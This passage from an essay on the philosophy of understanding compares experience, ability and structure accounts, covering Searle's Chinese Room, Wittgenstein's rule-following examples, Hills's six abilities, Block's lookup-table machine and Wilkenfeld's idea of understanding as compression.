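She clearly gains a vivid picture, but a vivid picture can be wrong. In the earlier paper, for example, Bourget recalls grasping the same fact better by comparing the sun to a basketball and the earth to an apple seed. A basketball is about 24 centimetres across, so the earth should be 2.2 millimetres across. An apple seed is usually seven or eight millimetres long, and its volume is several times too big. The comparison still gives people the impression of finally seeing how big the sun is.

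Bourget could fairly reply that an approximate ratio gives an approximate grasp, which the later theory allows. But the impression contains no sign of the error. A person finds the error by working out the cube root, which Tara could do before she saw the drawing and, on Bourget's view, before she had properly grasped the fact. Even with an accurate drawing, Tara needs some help of this kind. The sun's disc covers only about 12,000 times the area of the earth's, so she has to imagine the discs as balls to get a ratio of 1.3 million.

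She may also gain some modest abilities, such as sketching the sun and the earth without calculating, or noticing at a glance that a classroom poster has them badly out of proportion. An ability theorist would say that these abilities are her improved understanding. Bourget says that her abilities do not improve in proportion to her grasp, but the only measure of how much her grasp has improved is how it seems to her. She understands better how big the sun is, in that she can compare it directly with something she knows, but she does not understand any better why it is that big, which is the kind of question that concerns most philosophers who write about understanding.

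### McSweeney on matching thought and experience

Michaela McSweeney agrees with Bourget that grasping depends on experience, but thinks a person must also connect the experience with the thought. Her paper *Why Mary Left Her Room* describes an imaginary person who has learned all about agave plants from books without pictures. This person can say how two species differ, but cannot tell which is which when both are in front of her. Mary might likewise leave her room and be too frightened and confused by the colours to realise that she is seeing the red she has read about.

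McSweeney holds that people grasp something by matching what they experience with what they think. The idea comes from the philosopher Edmund Husserl, who called it fulfilment. Each match improves the grasp a little, so a botanist who has seen both a living agave and a botanical drawing of one grasps the width of its leaves better than someone who has seen only the drawing. McSweeney thinks people almost never grasp anything completely, because there are endless ways to experience the same fact. In earlier work, Bourget denied that a momentary grasp could be partial, and held that people who seem to half-grasp one thing fully grasp another that is similar but vaguer. McSweeney criticises that view, which Bourget gave up in a later theory.

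McSweeney also suggests that people who explain grasping by experience and people who explain it by inference may be talking about different things. This seems likely, because the reader of agave books and the botanist have different strengths, and it is hard to see why only one of those strengths should count as grasping.

### The man in the Chinese Room

One of the best-known arguments about machines also relies on the experience account. In 1980 John Searle, who knew no Chinese, imagined sitting in a closed room with boxes of Chinese symbols and a rulebook in English. People outside pass in questions in Chinese. Searle looks up the symbols by their shapes and passes back the symbols that the rules specify. His answers are so good that the people outside think a native speaker wrote them, but he does not understand a word of Chinese. A computer running a program does nothing more than follow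 such rules, so Searle concludes that running a program is not enough for understanding.

Searle's argument appeals to first-person experience. Nobody outside the room can find anything wrong with the answers. Searle knows that something is missing because it is obvious to the man in the room that he doesn't understand Chinese, just as it is obvious to him that he understands English. The man is much like Jack hearing the French news, except that he also has a rulebook that lets him reply.

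The most common objection is the systems reply. The man is only one part of a system that also includes the rulebook, the symbols and the paper he works on. The whole system may understand Chinese even though the man doesn't, just as a person can understand it though no single brain cell does. Searle answers that the man could memorise the rules, leave the room and do all the work in his head. The whole system would then be inside him, and he still wouldn't understand Chinese. If someone asked him in Chinese about hamburgers, he wouldn't know that the question was about food.

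Defenders of the systems reply can accept that the man would say in English that he doesn't understand Chinese, but he can only report what he finds in his own mind. If following the rules had produced a second mind that understood Chinese, he might be completely unaware of it. Anyone who asked in Chinese would be told that of course the speaker understood the questions. Searle finds it absurd that memorising some rules could produce a second mind, and many people agree, but their reason is that it seems incredible. The man's failure to notice any understanding does not settle the matter.

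The cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad thinks introspection is legitimate in this one case. Normally nobody can become another being to find out whether it understands. But if understanding requires only the right program, anyone who runs the program should understand, so Searle can run it and check whether he does. Harnad also says more plainly than Searle that the man fails to find the feeling of understanding Chinese. Harnad does not think this feeling is enough, since a speaker's words must also connect with the things they stand for. He therefore treats experience as only one requirement for understanding, whereas Bourget thinks grasping consists in it.

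An ability theorist need not accept that the missing feeling matters. On the ability account, understanding depends on what the man in the room, or the system, can do with Chinese. The man cannot follow a written Chinese warning about a fire in the room unless someone tells him what it means, so he lacks some abilities as well as the feeling. Searle's story therefore doesn't show which lack explains the verdict that he doesn't understand.

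Strawson describes a machine with a round hole and a square hole, through which round and square pieces drop into separate boxes. The machine sorts shapes, but few people would say that it has a mental ability, and Strawson thinks the main reason is that it has no experience. Strawson then defines a mental being as one that is capable of experience, but acknowledges, "I am expounding an intuition, not offering an argument."

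### The same experience in someone who has misunderstood

The main difficulty for the experience account is that someone who has misunderstood something could apparently have the same experience as someone who has understood it. False insights, in which people have an Aha experience about a wrong answer, are not examples of this, because Bourget does not identify grasping with the Aha experience. The student who thought that a weight on a spring had no acceleration at its lowest point is not an example either. The student probably pictured the weight standing still for an instant, while someone who understood would have pictured its velocity changing from downward to upward. The two might feel equally sure, but their experiences would differ in content, because only the second person's would be an experience of acceleration.

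In a harder case, the contents are the same as well. Bourget considers a person who has exactly the experiences an expert has when thinking about knowledge, but who reliably reasons as though people could know things that are false. The expert would never do this, since nobody can know that Paris is in Spain. The other person doesn't seem to grasp what knowledge is.

Bourget's answer depends on whether people can experience knowledge as such, the way they can experience redness. If they can experience only aspects of it, such as having a good reason, then neither the expert nor the confused person fully grasps what knowledge is, but the expert grasps it better, being disposed to call up the right aspects at the right moments. If people can experience knowledge as such, then the confused person does grasp what it is, and only makes mistakes in reasoning about it.

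The first answer is more believable, but it makes the difference between the two people depend on dispositions that Bourget himself describes as "inference-like". The second keeps to the theory, but it implies that somebody can grasp a thing fully and still get it systematically wrong. Grasping would then not be what teachers hope for in their students, or what patients hope for in their doctors.

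Bourget accepts a similar result for a creature, such as a beaver, that somehow experienced a complex fact but could not reason about it at all. A person who has a sudden revelation may be briefly unable to think about anything else, and Bourget is not inclined to say that this person fails to grasp it. If the inability can last for a moment, it is not clear why it could not be permanent. But the person will recover and use the revelation, which may be why it seems natural to say that they have grasped something.

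McSweeney's account separates grasping from being right even more openly. In one example, two people watch the video of George Floyd's murder by a police officer. One already believes that racist police violence is widespread in the United States, and the video may help her grasp this. The other believes that there are only a few bad officers, and the same video may help him grasp that. Both match what they see with what they think, and at least one has a false belief about the police. McSweeney accepts this, because people can grasp something false by imagining what it would be like if it were true.

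An experience account can therefore allow for misunderstanding in two ways. The person may experience the wrong content, as the student with the spring probably did. Or they may grasp the content, but it is false or they reason badly about it. People cannot easily tell from their own experience which of these has happened, if either has. Bourget notes that experiences in thought are hard to inspect because they have usually gone by the time people try. To find out what the student pictured at the bottom of the spring, a teacher will have to ask which way the acceleration points.

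## The case that understanding is an ability

According to the ability account, being able to answer this and similar questions correctly is at least part of understanding acceleration, whereas on the experience account the student's answer is only evidence of whether the student grasps it. Philosophers who hold the ability account often start from Ludwig Wittgenstein, who compared understanding with being able to play chess.

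### The cube and the pupil

In *Philosophical Investigations*, Wittgenstein (1953) asks how people can understand a familiar word as soon as they hear it. If a word's meaning lies in how people use it, and that use stretches over years, it is hard to see how anyone could take in the meaning all at once.

The picture that comes to mind when someone hears a word doesn't settle what they mean by it. Two people could imagine the same drawing of a cube but use "cube" for different shapes, and then they would not mean the same thing by it. If one of them called a triangular prism a cube, the drawing would seem to prove them wrong, but Wittgenstein replies that it is easy to think of a way of matching drawings to objects that makes this drawing fit the prism. Similarly, a picture of an old man on a steep path, leaning on a stick, looks like a picture of a man walking up, but it would look the same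 if he were sliding down. Imagining instructions along with the picture, such as lines joining the corners of two cubes, doesn't help, because people can apply the instructions in different ways too.

Wittgenstein next imagines a pupil learning to write the numbers in order. The pupil may write them at random or make a systematic mistake, such as writing 1, 0, 3, 2, 5, 4. Eventually the pupil continues correctly without help and has mastered the system, but Wittgenstein says nobody can name the number the pupil must reach to count as having mastered it.

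Even if a pupil has a formula in mind, we still have to see how the pupil uses it to tell whether the pupil understands, because a person can apply a formula, like a picture, in more than one way. Someone might object that understanding is the state that the right numbers come from, and that writing the numbers only applies it. Wittgenstein suspects that anyone who objects this way is thinking of something like a formula.

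Understanding would also be a strange mental state. A person can be in pain all day and can say when the pain eased, but it would be odd to ask someone when they stopped understanding a word, or whether they had understood it continuously since yesterday. A person who can play chess likewise has that ability even when they aren't making a move. Wittgenstein therefore treats "understand" as closely related to "can" and "is able to".

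The objector could still say that the state is in the brain, where it may last all day without anyone noticing. Wittgenstein answers that people would then need a way to identify the state apart from its effects. This argument is weaker than his others, because scientists may one day find such a way.

### "Now I can go on"

Sometimes people do seem to understand at a particular moment. In Wittgenstein's example, A writes down the numbers 1, 5, 11, 19, 29 while B looks for the rule and suddenly says, "Now I can go on!" Several different things might have happened to B:

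- B was trying out formulas. When A reached 19, B tried n² + n − 1, and the next number confirmed it.
- B thought of no formula but noticed that the differences between the numbers are 4, 6, 8 and 10.
- B recognised the series and just continued it, as most people would continue 1, 3, 5, 7, 9.
- B had a feeling of "That's easy!", rather like a quick, light breath.

Wittgenstein argues that none of these is the understanding itself. The formula could occur to someone who had no idea what to do with it, and the feeling could come to someone who then got stuck. He asks why a hidden process behind them all should be the understanding, even if researchers found one that happened every time. He also asks how the process could be hidden from B, who said "Now I understand" because B did understand. His advice is "don't think of understanding as a 'mental process' at all".

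The series itself shows how little B's experience settles. The formula n² + n − 1 gives 41 as the sixth number. But this longer formula fits the first five numbers equally well:

n² + n − 1 + (n − 1)(n − 2)(n − 3)(n − 4)(n − 5)

When n is 1, 2, 3, 4 or 5, one of the brackets is zero, so the added part is zero. When n is 6, the added part is 5 × 4 × 3 × 2 × 1 = 120, and the sixth number is 161. Adding only half of that part would give 101, and adding a 120th of it would give 42. With the right multiple, the series can continue with any number.

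Suppose C has also been watching and has picked up the longer formula. B and C have seen the same five numbers, feel the same relief and say the same words, but B writes 41 and C writes 161. An onlooker could not have worked out from the numbers or the feeling which rule each of them had understood. In Wittgenstein's example, a pupil who has learned to add two each time continues correctly up to 1000, then writes 1004, 1008, 1012 and can't see that anything has changed.

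In Wittgenstein's view, B has every right to say "Now I can go on" when the formula comes to mind if B has learned algebra and used such formulas before, because people with that background usually can go on. He suggests that the words can be more like a signal, and that they don't mean "I have just had an experience that usually leads to success". Others judge whether B gave the signal correctly by what B does next. Similarly, if someone holding a climber's rope shouts "I've got you!" without having fastened the rope, the signal is a mistake, however confident they feel.

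If B gets stuck after all, B may have been wrong about being able to go on, or may have been able to a moment ago and since lost the ability. Wittgenstein thinks the right description depends on the case. Similarly, a person who says they can lift a weight and then fails may have overestimated their strength, or may have just hurt their back.

### Kripke's sceptic

In a 1982 book on Wittgenstein, the philosopher Saul Kripke turned the problem of rival continuations into a general doubt about meaning. In his example, someone who has never added a number as large as 57 is asked for 68 + 57 and answers 125. A sceptic suggests that by "plus" they have always meant "quus", which gives the same results as addition when both numbers are below 57 and otherwise gives 5. On that rule, they should have answered 5. Their past answers fit both rules, and any instructions they once gave themselves could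 also be read in more than one way.

Kripke argues that even if the person was always disposed to answer 125, that does not establish what they meant. People are also disposed to make mistakes, so a disposition shows what they would say but not what they should say. The sceptic concludes that no fact about the person makes it true that they meant addition. If so, no fact could make it true that they had the ability to add, either.

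The philosopher John McDowell developed one of the main replies, which is that the sceptic wrongly assumes that understanding a rule means interpreting it. If it did, every interpretation would need another interpretation. Wittgenstein says there must be a way of grasping a rule without interpreting it, which shows in what people call following the rule or breaking it. Someone who has learned to add just adds, without choosing between plus and quus, and 125 is the right answer in the practice they have learned. Some philosophers are dissatisfied with this reply because it rejects the sceptic's demand instead of meeting it. But it does suggest how an ability theorist can allow for mistakes. The ability to add is the ability to get sums right, and a shared practice supplies the standard for what counts as right.

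### Ryle on knowing how

Gilbert Ryle, a philosopher at Oxford, made a related argument in *The Concept of Mind* (1949). He concluded that knowing how to do something does not consist in having first consulted facts about it. Many people had assumed that acting intelligently means considering the right rule and then following it. But a person can also consider rules intelligently or stupidly. If every intelligent act required an earlier act of considering, that earlier act would require another before it, and nobody could ever begin. A person may play chess well without being able to state the rules, or recite the rules and play badly.

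A single good performance still proves little. Ryle imagines a drunk chess player who makes a move that wrecks the opponent's plan. The spectators will put it down to luck if most of the drunk's other moves are illegal or pointless, and if the drunk could not explain the move or repeat it in a similar position. They judge by what else the player does and would do, so they don't need to find out what went through the drunk's mind during the move.

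### Hills's six abilities

Ryle's spectators know roughly what to look for in a chess player. Alison Hills has proposed a list for someone who understands why something is so. Suppose that a full, tightly closed glass bottle of water has burst in a freezer, because water expands when it freezes and the ice had no room. According to Hills, someone who understands why the bottle burst can do six things, at least to some extent:

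1. **Follow someone else's explanation.** When a friend explains about the ice, they can see how it accounts for the broken glass.
2. **Explain it in their own words.** They might say that the ice needed more space than the bottle had.
3. **Draw the conclusion from the reason.** If they hear only that someone left a full, closed bottle of water in the freezer overnight, they conclude that it has probably burst.
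4. **Draw a similar conclusion from a similar reason.** If they hear that an outdoor pipe is full of water and a hard frost is coming, they expect that the pipe may split.
5. **Give the reason for the fact.** When they find the broken bottle, they can say that the water froze and expanded.
6. **Give a similar reason for a similar fact.** If they hear that rocks on a mountain crack after cold nights, they suggest that water froze in small gaps in the rock.

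Hills says that a person who grasps the link between the ice and the broken bottle has that link under their control and can use it if they choose. She leaves open whether the abilities constitute understanding or come from it, but favours the view that they are at least part of it.

The list helps with some disputed cases. In *Recent Work in the Epistemology of Understanding*, Hannon retells one from the philosopher Daniel Wilkenfeld. Richard, an expert, correctly suspects that the space shuttle Challenger exploded because rubber seals called O-rings failed in the cold. A cover-up then gives him so much false evidence that he is only about 30% confident of this, though he still has a detailed model of how the seals could have caused the explosion. Wilkenfeld says that Richard understands why the shuttle exploded, but Hannon points out that if asked, Richard would give the wrong cause or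 say that he didn't understand. Richard could explain in detail how failed seals would destroy a shuttle, and could expect a similar failure in a similar rocket. But he could not be relied on for the fifth ability, giving the right reason for this explosion. He seems to understand a good deal about the explosion but not why it happened.

Philosophers also disagree about whether these abilities amount to more than knowledge. Hills describes a reader who works out from a good history book why Napoleon was a great general. A teacher the reader trusts then says that Napoleon was not a great general, and the reader ignores this, unaware that the teacher said it out of dislike for Napoleon. Hills thinks the reader still understands why Napoleon was great but no longer knows why, because the reader has disregarded what seems to be good evidence that he was not. Hannon does not share this intuition,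 and Hills admits that it sounds wrong to say "You understand why, but you do not know why."

Emily Sullivan objects in *Understanding: not know-how* that explaining, drawing conclusions and answering questions take the same kind of abilities as ordinary knowledge of facts, rather than practical skills like swimming. For example, someone who knows that it is raining can usually conclude that the washing is getting wet. Her objection matters for the comparison with Ryle, but much less for whether understanding is an ability, because knowing a fact may also involve abilities, and understanding why it holds may involve more of them.

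### What-if questions

A person could get through much of Hills's list with the wrong explanation. Someone who thinks the bottle burst because cold makes glass brittle would also expect the next full bottle to burst. A better test is to change one thing at a time. If the bottle had been half full, it would probably have survived, because the ice would have had room to expand. If it had been full of cooking oil, it would not have burst in this way, because oil shrinks as it sets. Someone who blames brittle glass would get both cases wrong.

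These are what-if questions, which the philosopher James Woodward made central to his account of causal explanation in 2003. For Woodward, an explanation shows how the thing explained would have differed if other things had been different, and in particular if someone had changed them. This helps with Friedman's barometer example, because forcing the needle down would not bring a storm. People who know only that barometers fall before storms can predict a storm but can't say what would happen if someone forced the needle down.

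Wilkenfeld objects that mathematics leaves no room for such questions, because its truths could not have been otherwise. The square root of 2 is irrational, meaning that no fraction of whole numbers equals it, and nothing could have made it rational. But one can still replace 2 with another number. The usual proof starts from the assumption that the square root of 2 is p/q in lowest terms, so that p² = 2q². Then p² is even, so p is even and p² is divisible by 4. This makes q² even, so q is also even, which contradicts the assumption that p/q is in lowest terms.

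A student who understands this proof should be able to say what happens if we try it on 4, whose square root is 2. Then p² = 4q², so p is still even, but q need not be, and there is no contradiction. A student who has only memorised the steps may well "prove" that the square root of 4 is irrational. So what-if questions can test understanding in mathematics too, although here they are not about what a cause would have done.

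### Control, prediction and explanation

Ylikoski builds on Woodward's questions. He holds that understanding consists of knowledge about how things depend on each other, and that people show it through their ability to control something, predict what it will do, or explain it. Each of these abilities comes in degrees. Other things being equal, a person understands a machine better if they can repair more kinds of fault in it, or predict its behaviour more precisely or in more circumstances.

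Someone who knows only that ice takes up more room than water can avoid bursting a bottle in the freezer by leaving plenty of space. Someone who also knows that water expands by about 9% when it freezes can work out that a litre of water needs a bottle of at least 1.09 litres, with about 8% of it left empty. Both understand why full bottles burst, but the second can answer more questions about nearly full ones.

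None of the three abilities is enough for every case. Historians cannot change the course of a past war to show that they understand it. A person may also predict something well without being able to say how, and Ylikoski thinks that science requires people to state the principles behind their predictions. It is also hard to compare two people when each is better at a different ability. An experienced baker may be able to rescue almost any dough but explain very little, while a chemist can explain yeast and gluten but bake a bad loaf. Ylikoski's phrase "other things being equal" gives no way to rank them overall. He would ask what each of them understands, as he does with computer users, some of whom know about the software and others about the hardware. For most purposes, this is more useful than a ranking.

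### Using a theory without calculating

De Regt's account of scientific understanding focuses on the skills a scientist needs to use a theory. In a podcast interview, Brain Inspired's *Henk De Regt* (2025), he says that scientists understand something by using a theory to build a simplified model of it, which they can do only if the theory is intelligible to them. His test for intelligibility is whether they can recognise what typically follows from the theory without doing an exact calculation.

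For example, the kinetic theory of gases describes a gas as many moving molecules. Someone who finds the theory intelligible can see at once what will happen to the air in a sealed can on a fire. Its molecules will move faster and hit the walls harder and more often, so the pressure will rise. A student might calculate the exact new pressure from an equation and still have no idea why it rises. Some critics see nothing wrong with exact calculation, and de Regt can agree. The test leaves calculation out because people can do it by following a recipe, as some of Mazur's students did.

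De Regt took the test from a remark by the physicist Werner Heisenberg. Heisenberg's version of quantum mechanics was highly abstract, and his rival Erwin Schrödinger thought that nobody could understand it because nobody could picture what it described. De Regt argues that a theory's intelligibility depends partly on the skills of the people using it. One physicist may need a picture to see a theory's consequences, while another can see them from the equations. Schrödinger may therefore have needed a picture to understand the theory even if Heisenberg did not.

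The interviewer calls this account "borderline behaviorism". De Regt and his colleagues have started work on a common test of understanding for people and machines, which includes what-if questions. But de Regt still hesitates to say that a machine that did well on it would really understand. If understanding is just having the right abilities, his hesitation makes sense only because the test might miss some of them.

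### Leaving out feelings and inner states

The philosophers Sven Delarivière and Bart Van Kerkhove hold that to understand something is to have enough of the abilities appropriate to it in the context. In their view, feelings may help people learn, but they don't determine whether someone has understood. The philosopher Finnur Dellsén describes a girl called Alice who has failed all her schoolwork this year and then proves Pythagoras's theorem by herself. To her, the attempt seems no different from her failures. Dellsén says that she clearly understands the theorem, while Hannon wonders whether she was just lucky. An ability theorist would ask Alice what goes wrong if the triangle has no right angle. If she can answer that and similar questions, she was not just lucky, however unsure she feels.

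Delarivière and Van Kerkhove also leave out inner states, for two main reasons. First, nobody can observe another person's mental states except through what that person does. If understanding geometry meant having the right images in mind, nobody could say whether Euclid understood it. Second, people can't tell which inner states are the right ones without looking at abilities. If a brilliant geometer turned out to think in a completely unexpected way, mathematicians would accept that there was another way to understand geometry, rather than decide that the geometer had never understood it.

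The argument from observation is not very strong. Astronomers first detected Neptune by its pull on Uranus, but Neptune is not a pull on Uranus. Similarly, people might detect understanding through performance even if understanding is something else. The case of the geometer is more persuasive because it suggests that performance determines what counts as understanding, and is not just the easiest thing to check.

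This view also allows that people can understand more than they can put into words. The mathematician Reuben Hersh wrote that students learn to prove things by watching and copying their professors, and then pass on the skill without being able to say what a proof is. It would be strange to deny that they understand proof. On the ability account, they lack one of the relevant abilities but have many others.

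### People who understand but cannot perform

A stroke in 1995 left the French magazine editor Jean-Dominique Bauby almost completely paralysed, but he could still blink his left eye. He dictated a book by blinking when an assistant, reading out the alphabet, reached the letter he wanted. He obviously understood French before anyone had arranged this. An ability theorist can say that he had the ability all along and lacked only a way to use it, just as a singer with tape over their mouth still has the ability to sing.

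This is harder to say about a person who is permanently paralyzed and can't even blink. Such a person may still follow a conversation and draw conclusions from it. Hills can count this as using the abilities on her list, since a person can draw a conclusion without announcing it. Delarivière and Van Kerkhove, who explain abilities by outward acts, have to say that the person would respond correctly if the paralysis went away. That is probably true, but it is true because of what is going on in the person now, which they wanted to leave out of their explanation.

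Exam panic is an easier case. A student who could answer every question the night before goes blank in the exam and remembers everything on the way home. We can say that the student had the ability throughout or lost it for an hour, and it matters little which. But almost anyone who fails can claim to have panicked, so the excuse is convincing only if the student does well once the panic has passed, on new questions as well as those from the exam.

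### Performers who have only memorised

Memorising creates the opposite problem, because it lets people perform without understanding. A student could memorise that bottles burst because water expands, along with a paraphrase. The student would then seem to have most of Hills's abilities, as long as the examiner asked only about bottles. Memorising this explanation would not help with the cracked rocks or the bottle of oil unless the student had memorised those answers too.

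Delarivière and Van Kerkhove therefore say that the student's problem is how much they can't do. The memorised answers are real successes, but there are far too few of them. This explains why teachers use unfamiliar questions, and why a pupil who knows the seven times table but can't work out 7 × 13 doesn't understand multiplication very well. The verdict is less clear for something whose stock of answers never runs out, such as Block's imaginary machine. Delarivière and Van Kerkhove think understanding becomes harder to deny as the range of abilities grows.

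In *A New Account of Pragmatic Understanding*, Stuart proposes a stricter standard, on which practical understanding requires skills and not just abilities. People learn skills for particular tasks, have some control over how they use them, and are responsible for having them. Someone who had memorized a whole answer book might be responsible for a feat of memory, but not for a skill in physics. But under this standard, whether people understand no longer depends only on what they can do, because it also depends on how they acquired their skills.

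### What an ability rests on

Sugar dissolves in water because of how its molecules are built, and people presumably also have their abilities because of some fact about them. When B says "Now I can go on", B has not yet written 41. If B is already right, something must make it true that B would write 41 and not 161.

Wittgenstein points to the circumstances, such as B's lessons in algebra. But lessons can't be the whole answer, because two people may have had the same lessons and one may have forgotten everything. The difference between them now must lie in what each has retained.

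Most ability theorists can accept this. Ylikoski thinks it plausible that people need an inner model to understand, but says the model is only a cause of understanding. Different people may have the same ability for different reasons, and scientists also rely on diagrams, instruments and notes outside their heads. People judge whether someone understands by checking the person's performance against a standard, and they would call an inner model correct only if it led to correct performance.

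Suppose B and D both continue the series. B uses the formula, while D has noticed only that the differences grow by two, and adds 12 to 29, then 14 to 41, then 16 to 55. Both write 41, 55, 71, so at first nobody could tell them apart. But if someone asks for the hundredth number, B can work out 100² + 100 − 1 and answer 10,099 almost immediately, while D needs 95 additions, starting from 29. An ability theorist would say that B understands the series better because B can do this, whereas on the structure account B's better understanding explains the ability.

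## The case that understanding is the structure behind the ability

According to the structure account, B's understanding of the number series consists in having something like the formula n² + n − 1. This understanding causes both B's correct answers and the relief B feels when the formula comes to mind. B therefore understands the series before writing anything down, and still understands it when asleep. Bengson (2017), in *The Unity of Understanding*, similarly holds that a clown who is good at falling over still understands how to fall while resting.

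An ability theorist can agree, since B also has the ability while asleep. The two accounts conflict only if two speakers could do exactly the same things by different means, and only one of them understood.

### A machine with a reply to everything

In *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), Ned Block tries to describe such a case. He starts from the idea that to be intelligent, at least in conversation, is to be able to reply sensibly to whatever anyone says. By "intelligent" he means able to think at all, not clever. He then imagines a machine that has this ability:

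1. Programmers list every series of sentences that people could type in an hour.
2. They keep those that read as conversations in which the second speaker always replies sensibly. To make the replies consistent, they might use what Block's Aunt Bertha would say.
3. When someone types a sentence, the machine finds the stored conversations that begin with it, picks one at random and prints its second sentence.
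4. When the person answers, the machine finds the stored conversations that begin with those three sentences, picks one and prints the fourth. It continues like this until the hour is up.

Block concludes that the machine has "the intelligence of a toaster". If it makes a good pun, one of the programmers thought of that pun. Someone who knew only English could do the same in Chinese by memorising enough replies.

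One objection is that Block has changed the meaning of "intelligent", since people normally judge intelligence by what someone can do. Block answers with a story about Jones, who plays chess against two grandmasters at once. Jones lets the first grandmaster open, plays the same move against the second, copies the second's reply on the first board, and keeps relaying moves this way. He will win one game and lose the other, or draw both. Jones seems brilliant until people learn that he got the trick from a comic book. They then change their minds about him, but they still mean the same thing by "intelligent".

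Block claims only that some ways of producing the right behaviour, such as looking up every reply, are not intelligent. He doesn't require everything intelligent to work as people do. If Martians turned out to think very differently, he would consider it chauvinism to call them unintelligent for that reason.

Nobody could build this machine. With a vocabulary of 20,000 words, the number of possible ten-word strings is

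20,000¹⁰ ≈ 10⁴³

Most of these are nonsense, but an hour's conversation is also much longer than ten words. At 40 words a minute, it would contain 2,400. Even if the questioner typed only half of them and had only two words to choose from at each point, the programmers would have to prepare for 2¹²⁰⁰ conversations, or about 10³⁶¹. The observable universe contains only about 10⁸⁰ atoms. Block claims only that the machine is possible in principle.

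### Two ways to add

A much smaller table makes the same contrast. Suppose one pupil has memorised the sum of every pair of numbers from 0 to 999. That is 1,000 × 1,000, or a million entries. Another pupil knows only the 100 sums of single digits, from 0 + 0 to 9 + 9, and a rule for carrying. To add 478 and 356, the second pupil works from the right:

- 8 + 6 = 14, so write 4 and carry 1.
- 7 + 5 + 1 = 13, so write 3 and carry 1.
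- 4 + 3 + 1 = 8, so the answer is 834.

The two pupils give the same answers to all million questions, but the second can also add longer numbers without learning anything new. The first would need a table of 100 million entries to add numbers of up to four digits, and a table of 10⁸⁰ entries, about one for each atom in the observable universe, to add numbers of up to forty digits.

Their mistakes would differ too. If one entry in the first pupil's table is wrong, one sum comes out wrong. If the second pupil thinks that 8 + 6 is 13, nearly 30,000 of the million sums come out wrong, even if the pupil gets 6 + 8 right. A teacher could often work out from a page of mistakes how a pupil was adding.

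### What the ability theorist can reply

An ability theorist can treat the first pupil like the one who knew the seven times table but couldn't work out 7 × 13. A real ability covers new cases, and the first pupil can't add four-digit numbers. This reply succeeds against any lookup table that anyone could build. Someone who answers many varied questions they could not have prepared for must be doing something other than looking up answers.

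It works less well against Block's machine, because the programmers have prepared for everything that anyone could type in an hour. The ability theorist might object that an hour is an arbitrary limit. Block answers that the programmers could in principle prepare for a conversation of any given length. The machine would still fail in a longer conversation, but people have limits too. Nobody could live long enough to add two trillion-digit numbers, but we don't conclude that nobody understands addition.

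*Behaviorism and psychologism*, a reply to Block, argues that the machine's linguistic behaviour, rather than its internal processing, shows that it lacks intelligence. The machine does have odd gaps, such as being unable to discuss this morning's news, which happened after its programmers finished their work. But Block points out that Robinson Crusoe couldn't either, and he was intelligent.

Ability theorists can either accept that Block's machine understands or add a condition about how the ability arises. If they add the condition, they accept part of the structure account. But the example gives them no reason to distrust ordinary tests, since no examiner will encounter such a machine. Good answers to unfamiliar questions remain strong evidence of understanding, whether or not understanding consists in being able to give them.

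Block says his machine lacks the "richness" of processing that intelligence requires, and wishes he could say more about what this richness is. The main versions of the structure account can be read as attempts to say more, at least about understanding.

### Knowing what depends on what

For Grimm, understanding why something happened is a kind of knowledge of what it depended on. Suppose a short circuit stops your refrigerator, and someone then unplugs it for fear of fire. You find it warm and dark inside, notice that it is unplugged, and immediately think you see why it stopped. Your explanation makes sense to you, but you don't understand why the refrigerator stopped, because unplugging it wasn't the cause.

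Michael Strevens puts the same idea in terms of explanation, holding that to understand something is to grasp a correct explanation of it. According to Hannon, Strevens doesn't try to define grasping, but compares it to knowing a fact with a more intimate acquaintance. Khalifa, in *EMU Defended*, thinks philosophers of science hardly need a separate theory of understanding. He suggests that any philosophically important idea about scientific understanding can be restated without loss as one about how people know scientific explanations.

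*Towards a Knowledge-Based Account of Understanding* (Kelp, 2017) extends the knowledge view to whole subjects. A person would understand a subject perfectly if they knew everything about it and their knowledge was fully connected. The closer someone comes to this, the better they understand the subject. How close they must come to count as understanding it depends on the context. Primary school teachers may say that an eight-year-old understands human evolution, but a committee choosing a biology professor would not.

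Kelp requires the knowledge to be connected because a person could learn every fact about a subject from a different source and never put them together. Bengson takes an example from Charles Dickens's *Hard Times*, where the schoolboy Bitzer's definition of a horse begins "Quadruped. Graminivorous. Forty teeth". Bitzer knows that horses eat grass and that 24 of their teeth are grinders, but his list doesn't link the grinders to the grass. For Kelp, a person's knowledge is connected when their beliefs rest on each other in the same way that the facts explain and support each other.

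Bengson doubts that the structure must always be an explanation. Expert baseball batters succeed partly by repeatedly moving their gaze ahead of the ball to where it will be next, but they don't know they do this. He thinks they still understand how to bat, because they have an accurate and well-connected conception of what to do, even if they can't put it into words. This is plausible for batting, but it matters less for understanding why something happened, because there people are looking for an explanation.

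### A small store from which much follows

Daniel Wilkenfeld, who teaches logic, observes that a student who has just crammed for an exam may be able to recite more facts about the subject than he can. The student may even have memorised a proof of 20 or 30 steps that Wilkenfeld does not know by heart, but Wilkenfeld can rebuild it from a few basic facts, rules and strategies. In *Understanding as Compression*, he proposes that understanding is having a small store of this kind and being able to generate the rest from it. On this account, one person understands something better than another to the extent that they can produce more useful information about it from a smaller accurate representation.

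To measure size, Wilkenfeld borrows an idea from statistics called minimum description length:

total length = length of the rule + length of whatever the rule leaves out

A short rule and the first digit are enough to describe a sequence of a million digits that alternates between 0 and 1. If ten of the digits break the pattern, the description must also include their positions. By this measure, the pupil who adds by carrying has a far shorter description of addition than the pupil with the table.

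Compression also explains why memorised knowledge is fragile. Wilkenfeld recalls a fellow graduate student who memorised a proof so that he could write it out quickly in an exam. If he had forgotten even a trivial step, he would have been lost, whereas an experienced logician could have worked it out.

But a short rule is not always enough for understanding. A pupil may carry correctly without knowing why the method works. Another, who knows that the carried 1 stands for ten units, can adapt the method to hours and minutes, where it stands for sixty. Adding 2 hours 50 minutes to 1 hour 25 minutes gives 75 in the minutes column, so this pupil writes 15, carries 1 and gets 4 hours 15 minutes. Wilkenfeld can say that the second pupil understands addition better because the same idea lets them solve more kinds of problem.

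Compression can also remove important information. Wei (2026), in *Better Understanding, Understanding Better*, gives the example of a forest fire that might have started from lightning, arson, a campfire or a power line. The explanation "one of those four" covers every possibility but doesn't identify the cause. Wei's formal logic of understanding therefore ranks a combined explanation like this below each of the specific ones.

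A computer might also compress a proof by noticing that certain symbols often occur in a row, which has nothing to do with why the proof works. Wilkenfeld replies that his account is about people, who would hardly ever store a proof that way. This is reasonable for people, but a machine may well find patterns that no person would use, so compression alone doesn't show whether a machine understands.

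### Structures that do nothing

Suppose a third pupil can recite the carrying rule but adds 478 and 356 by writing 7, 12 and 14 side by side, to get 71214. The pupil remembers the right rule, but it has no effect on how the pupil adds. If having the right structure were enough, this pupil would understand addition as well as the one who gets 834.

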